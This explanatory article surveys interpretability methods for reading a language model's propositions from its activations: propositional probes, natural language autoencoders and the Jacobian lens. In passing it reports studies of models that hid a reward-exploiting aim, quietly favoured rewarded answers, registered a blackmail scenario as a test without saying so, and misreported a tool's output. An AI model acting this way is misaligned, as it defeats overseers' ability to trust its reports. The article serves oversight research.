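No log could be complete, because a system that believes that Riga is in Latvia arguably also believes that Riga is in Latvia or Madrid is in Norway, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore log only the active attitudes or the most significant ones. Some of a system's propositions might not translate into any human language, and the log would need new notation for those. A fuller log would also give the system's reasons by linking each entry to the earlier ones that led to it.

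He thinks this is possible because philosophers have theories of what gives an internal state its content. Most appeal to the information the state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. In 1974, David Lewis imagined using such a theory to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person's brain, but researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. With a complete theory of content, they could in principle calculate the log.

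There is no complete theory, however, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. On a popular view, content also depends on a system's surroundings. For example, whether a state represents water depends partly on whether it has the right causal connection to water, which we can't determine from the activations alone.

Sparse autoencoders can already list the concepts active in a model, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a mixture of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, and just over half of London's boroughs had their own. About 100 entries were active at a time. But a list of active concepts doesn't show which propositions they form.

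### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, recovered whole statements by combining probes for concepts with a test for binding. They used Tulu-2-13b, an assistant built on Llama 2, and short texts about two people. Each person has a name, a home country, a job and a favourite food, so each text contains six propositions to find. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method has three steps:

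1. **Find the names and attributes.** Each job has its own direction, which is the average activation for that job minus the average for all jobs. At every token, the probe picks the job with the highest dot product, or none if all are below a threshold. Similar probes find names, countries and foods.
2. **Measure binding.** Part of each activation indicates which other words the word belongs with. "Greg" and "nurse" have matching values there, so they get a high binding score.
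3. **Pair them up.** Each attribute goes to the name with the highest score. If "nurse" scores 0.9 with "Greg" and 0.2 with "Laura" (invented numbers), the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

To find where the model represents binding, meaning which attributes belong to which person, the researchers first erased the difference between two people's binding information, which should leave the model guessing who lives where. They then calculated which small changes to the representations of a name and a country together would make the right answer more likely again. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the binding. When the researchers swapped two names' values in those dimensions, the model answered as if the two people had swapped attributes, so it uses this information.

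The probes were trained only on sentences from a fixed template, but were also tested on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, the model was also asked about each text. The exact score is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct propositions and no others. The overlap is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If one of a text's six pairings is wrong, its exact score is 0 and its overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

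| Text | Answers, exact | Answers, overlap | Probes, exact | Probes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

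In the last two rows, the model's answers no longer match the text, but most of the propositions are still in its activations. This is less surprising in the case with the instruction, because a model that follows the instruction has to work out the right answer to avoid giving it. The model trained to answer wrongly provides a better example of an unexpressed proposition, but even there, the probes got the whole list of propositions right for only 9% of texts.

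In a third test, the texts gave each person's gender and job, and some texts went against stereotypes. Both the model's answers and the probes did worse on those texts, but the probes were much less biased. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect how the model binds people to jobs, and some affects only its answers.

These probes recover propositions using names and attributes from a fixed list, which limits what they can make up. But they cover only three relations, and the type of attribute determines which one they output, so a job always produces WorksAs. The procedure can't output "not", so "Greg is not a nurse" would probably still produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It also doesn't recover attitudes, so the output could be the same whether a text states that Greg is a nurse or asks the reader to suppose it. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but far from open-ended.

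Longer texts raise another problem, because facts change partway through. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with descriptions of boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes did not find the overall state of the boxes in the activation at the final token. Logging the latest state of such a text would therefore require combining information from several positions.

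### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without fixed lists. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes the average of

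‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. This is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a closer reconstruction.

The researchers measure success by R², here the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction explains. The trained systems reached an R² of 0.6 to 0.8.

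This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the source texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an R² of 0.3–0.4 before the main training started. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the verbalizer's texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

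They also tested whether the texts contained information that the activation should carry, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores on five tests of this general kind improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%, so the first stage of training had already produced most of the result.

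The method's main advantage is that it can suggest propositions nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. To find this with an ordinary probe, someone would have had to suspect already that the model was inferring the user's native language.

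### What the verbalizer may have made up

The verbalizer often gets details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Its claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than its claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens, and removing them usually harms the reconstruction more. Both signs help to identify true claims, though the second is too noisy to settle individual cases. The evidence for both also comes from claims about the passage, which anyone can check against the passage. A claim about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way.

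The verbalizer may also draw on information in its own weights, since it starts as a copy of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. This version had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed biases in the models that score chatbots' answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The verbalizer sometimes named the Oxford study, although the verbalizer's own training data never mentioned it. Naming the study gives an auditor a useful clue whatever its source, but it is weaker evidence about the activation, because the verbalizer started as a copy of a model trained on those documents.

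Causal interventions provide better evidence. The researchers can edit the verbalizer's text, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and add the difference to the model's activation. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the verbalizer's text with mouse-related ones, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result may only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes the word "mouse" more likely.

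A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the text increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. "Penalised" doesn't name any kind of number, so its effect depended on the text's reference to even numbers, which makes the change close to editing a proposition. However, the model's original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

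### A model that registered a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the verbalizer's texts included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

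Because nobody can check these texts against what the model really believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in ways that should strengthen or weaken any belief that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the responses in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if the text for any of those tokens indicated a test.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
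| 16 evaluations | More than 5% of conversations were aware in 10 of them, and in 7 of those 10 no response mentioned a test |
| 50 ordinary coding sessions | Two were aware, and both were about designing evaluations |
| Pushing activations towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness rose or fell accordingly |
| Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | Awareness fell or stayed the same, though some differences may be noise |

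The pattern is good evidence that the activations carry something related to tests that the responses don't mention. It is weaker evidence for the belief "I am being tested", because a signal for artificial-looking text would also be stronger in evaluations and weaker after a realistic rewrite. The researchers tried to address this by excluding texts that only described the task's format, for example as an exam question.

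The researchers point out that the percentages aren't degrees of belief either. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model expressed it in words, because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. The method can output a complete proposition with an attitude, but the verbalizer writes the sentence. The experiments support the general theme of that sentence better than its exact content.

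### The Jacobian lens

The directions for "spider" and "ant" that researchers swapped in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a third method, the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

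J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t).

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_(final, t′) is the activation at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The fraction is a table of how much each number in the second activation changes per small change in each number in the first. The method reads an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

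Averaging matters because a change to an activation can affect a word for reasons specific to one text, such as the need for a rhyme. Over a thousand texts, most of these effects should cancel out, leaving a general tendency to put a concept into words when the occasion arises.

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. After they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They also split activations for various concepts into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

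The method finds lens directions by their effect on words, so some connection between the lens and the model's answers is built in. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a fairer test. On 90 such questions, swapping the lens part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the lens directions.

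Other experiments tested how widely the model uses this information:

- **Silent arithmetic.** The model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The top words included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither appeared in the output.
- **One swap, several questions.** Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question, including some about animals, months and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.
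- **Removal.** Removing the ten most active lens directions over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions.

The researchers compare these directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a shared space whose contents many specialised processes can use. The model's workspace typically holds about 25 active directions and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

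The lens recovers concepts, and the person reading its output has to supply the rest of the proposition and the attitude. In some safety tests, its list of top-ranked words included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. But "fake" could describe an email, a company or the whole conversation, and the list doesn't show which. The lens can't make up a story as the verbalizer can, because it only multiplies the activation by fixed numbers. However, it always ranks some words first, even in roughly the first third of the layers, where the list is mostly noise.

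The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The basic form of the lens also covers only single tokens, so it would miss "Riga" in a model that splits the name into two tokens.

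### Can a model report its own states?

A thought log would be much easier to make if a model could describe its own states accurately. Chalmers considers using a model's written reasoning as a log, since it already consists of propositions. He objects that such reasoning often misstates why the model gave an answer and probably leaves out important attitudes. Asking a follow-up question such as "Was that a test?" has similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model may work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model may not answer honestly.

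In a more direct experiment from the work on the Jacobian lens, researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the activations at the user's message, the model reported lightning at the right point in its answer and didn't mention it earlier. It also named the right concept in most trials with other concepts. A model's reports about itself can therefore depend on its activations.

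This doesn't show that the model can detect whether someone has implanted a thought. When the researchers implanted nothing but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an implanted thought, the most likely continuation was "elephant". That word had a source in the activations, since it was already on the lens's list at an earlier position, but the claim was false. A better test would let the model answer "nothing" and count how often it did so correctly.

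After the researchers removed the most active lens directions, the model described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Its descriptions of a person opening an unexpected letter became flatter too. The directions seem to support writing about experience in general, so the change is not evidence that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

Anthropic asked for a public review of this work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, whether or not the comparison with the brain holds, and that the comparison seems to have led to useful predictions. Its author's views on whether models are conscious hardly changed. The review also warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the results are known. Some of the findings, however, came in response to outside questions. Dehaene, Naccache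 and colleagues (2026), in commentaries hosted by Anthropic, report that the paper was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their queries.

### Checking one method with another

Since each method has different weaknesses, researchers can use one to suggest a proposition and another to test it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number.

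The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how activity in one part of a network affects another, supported this explanation. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the wrongly reported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The evidence about deception still comes only from the verbalizer.

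Researchers can also use a suggestion as the starting point for an ordinary probe. If the verbalizer's output mentions a meeting in Riga, they can write matched examples about Riga and other cities, then run the same checks as for any other unexpressed proposition. They should include nearby alternatives such as Tallinn, because the output is more likely to have the right theme than the right name.

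The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In longer texts, researchers have to choose where to look, and they may miss a proposition that is active only somewhere else.
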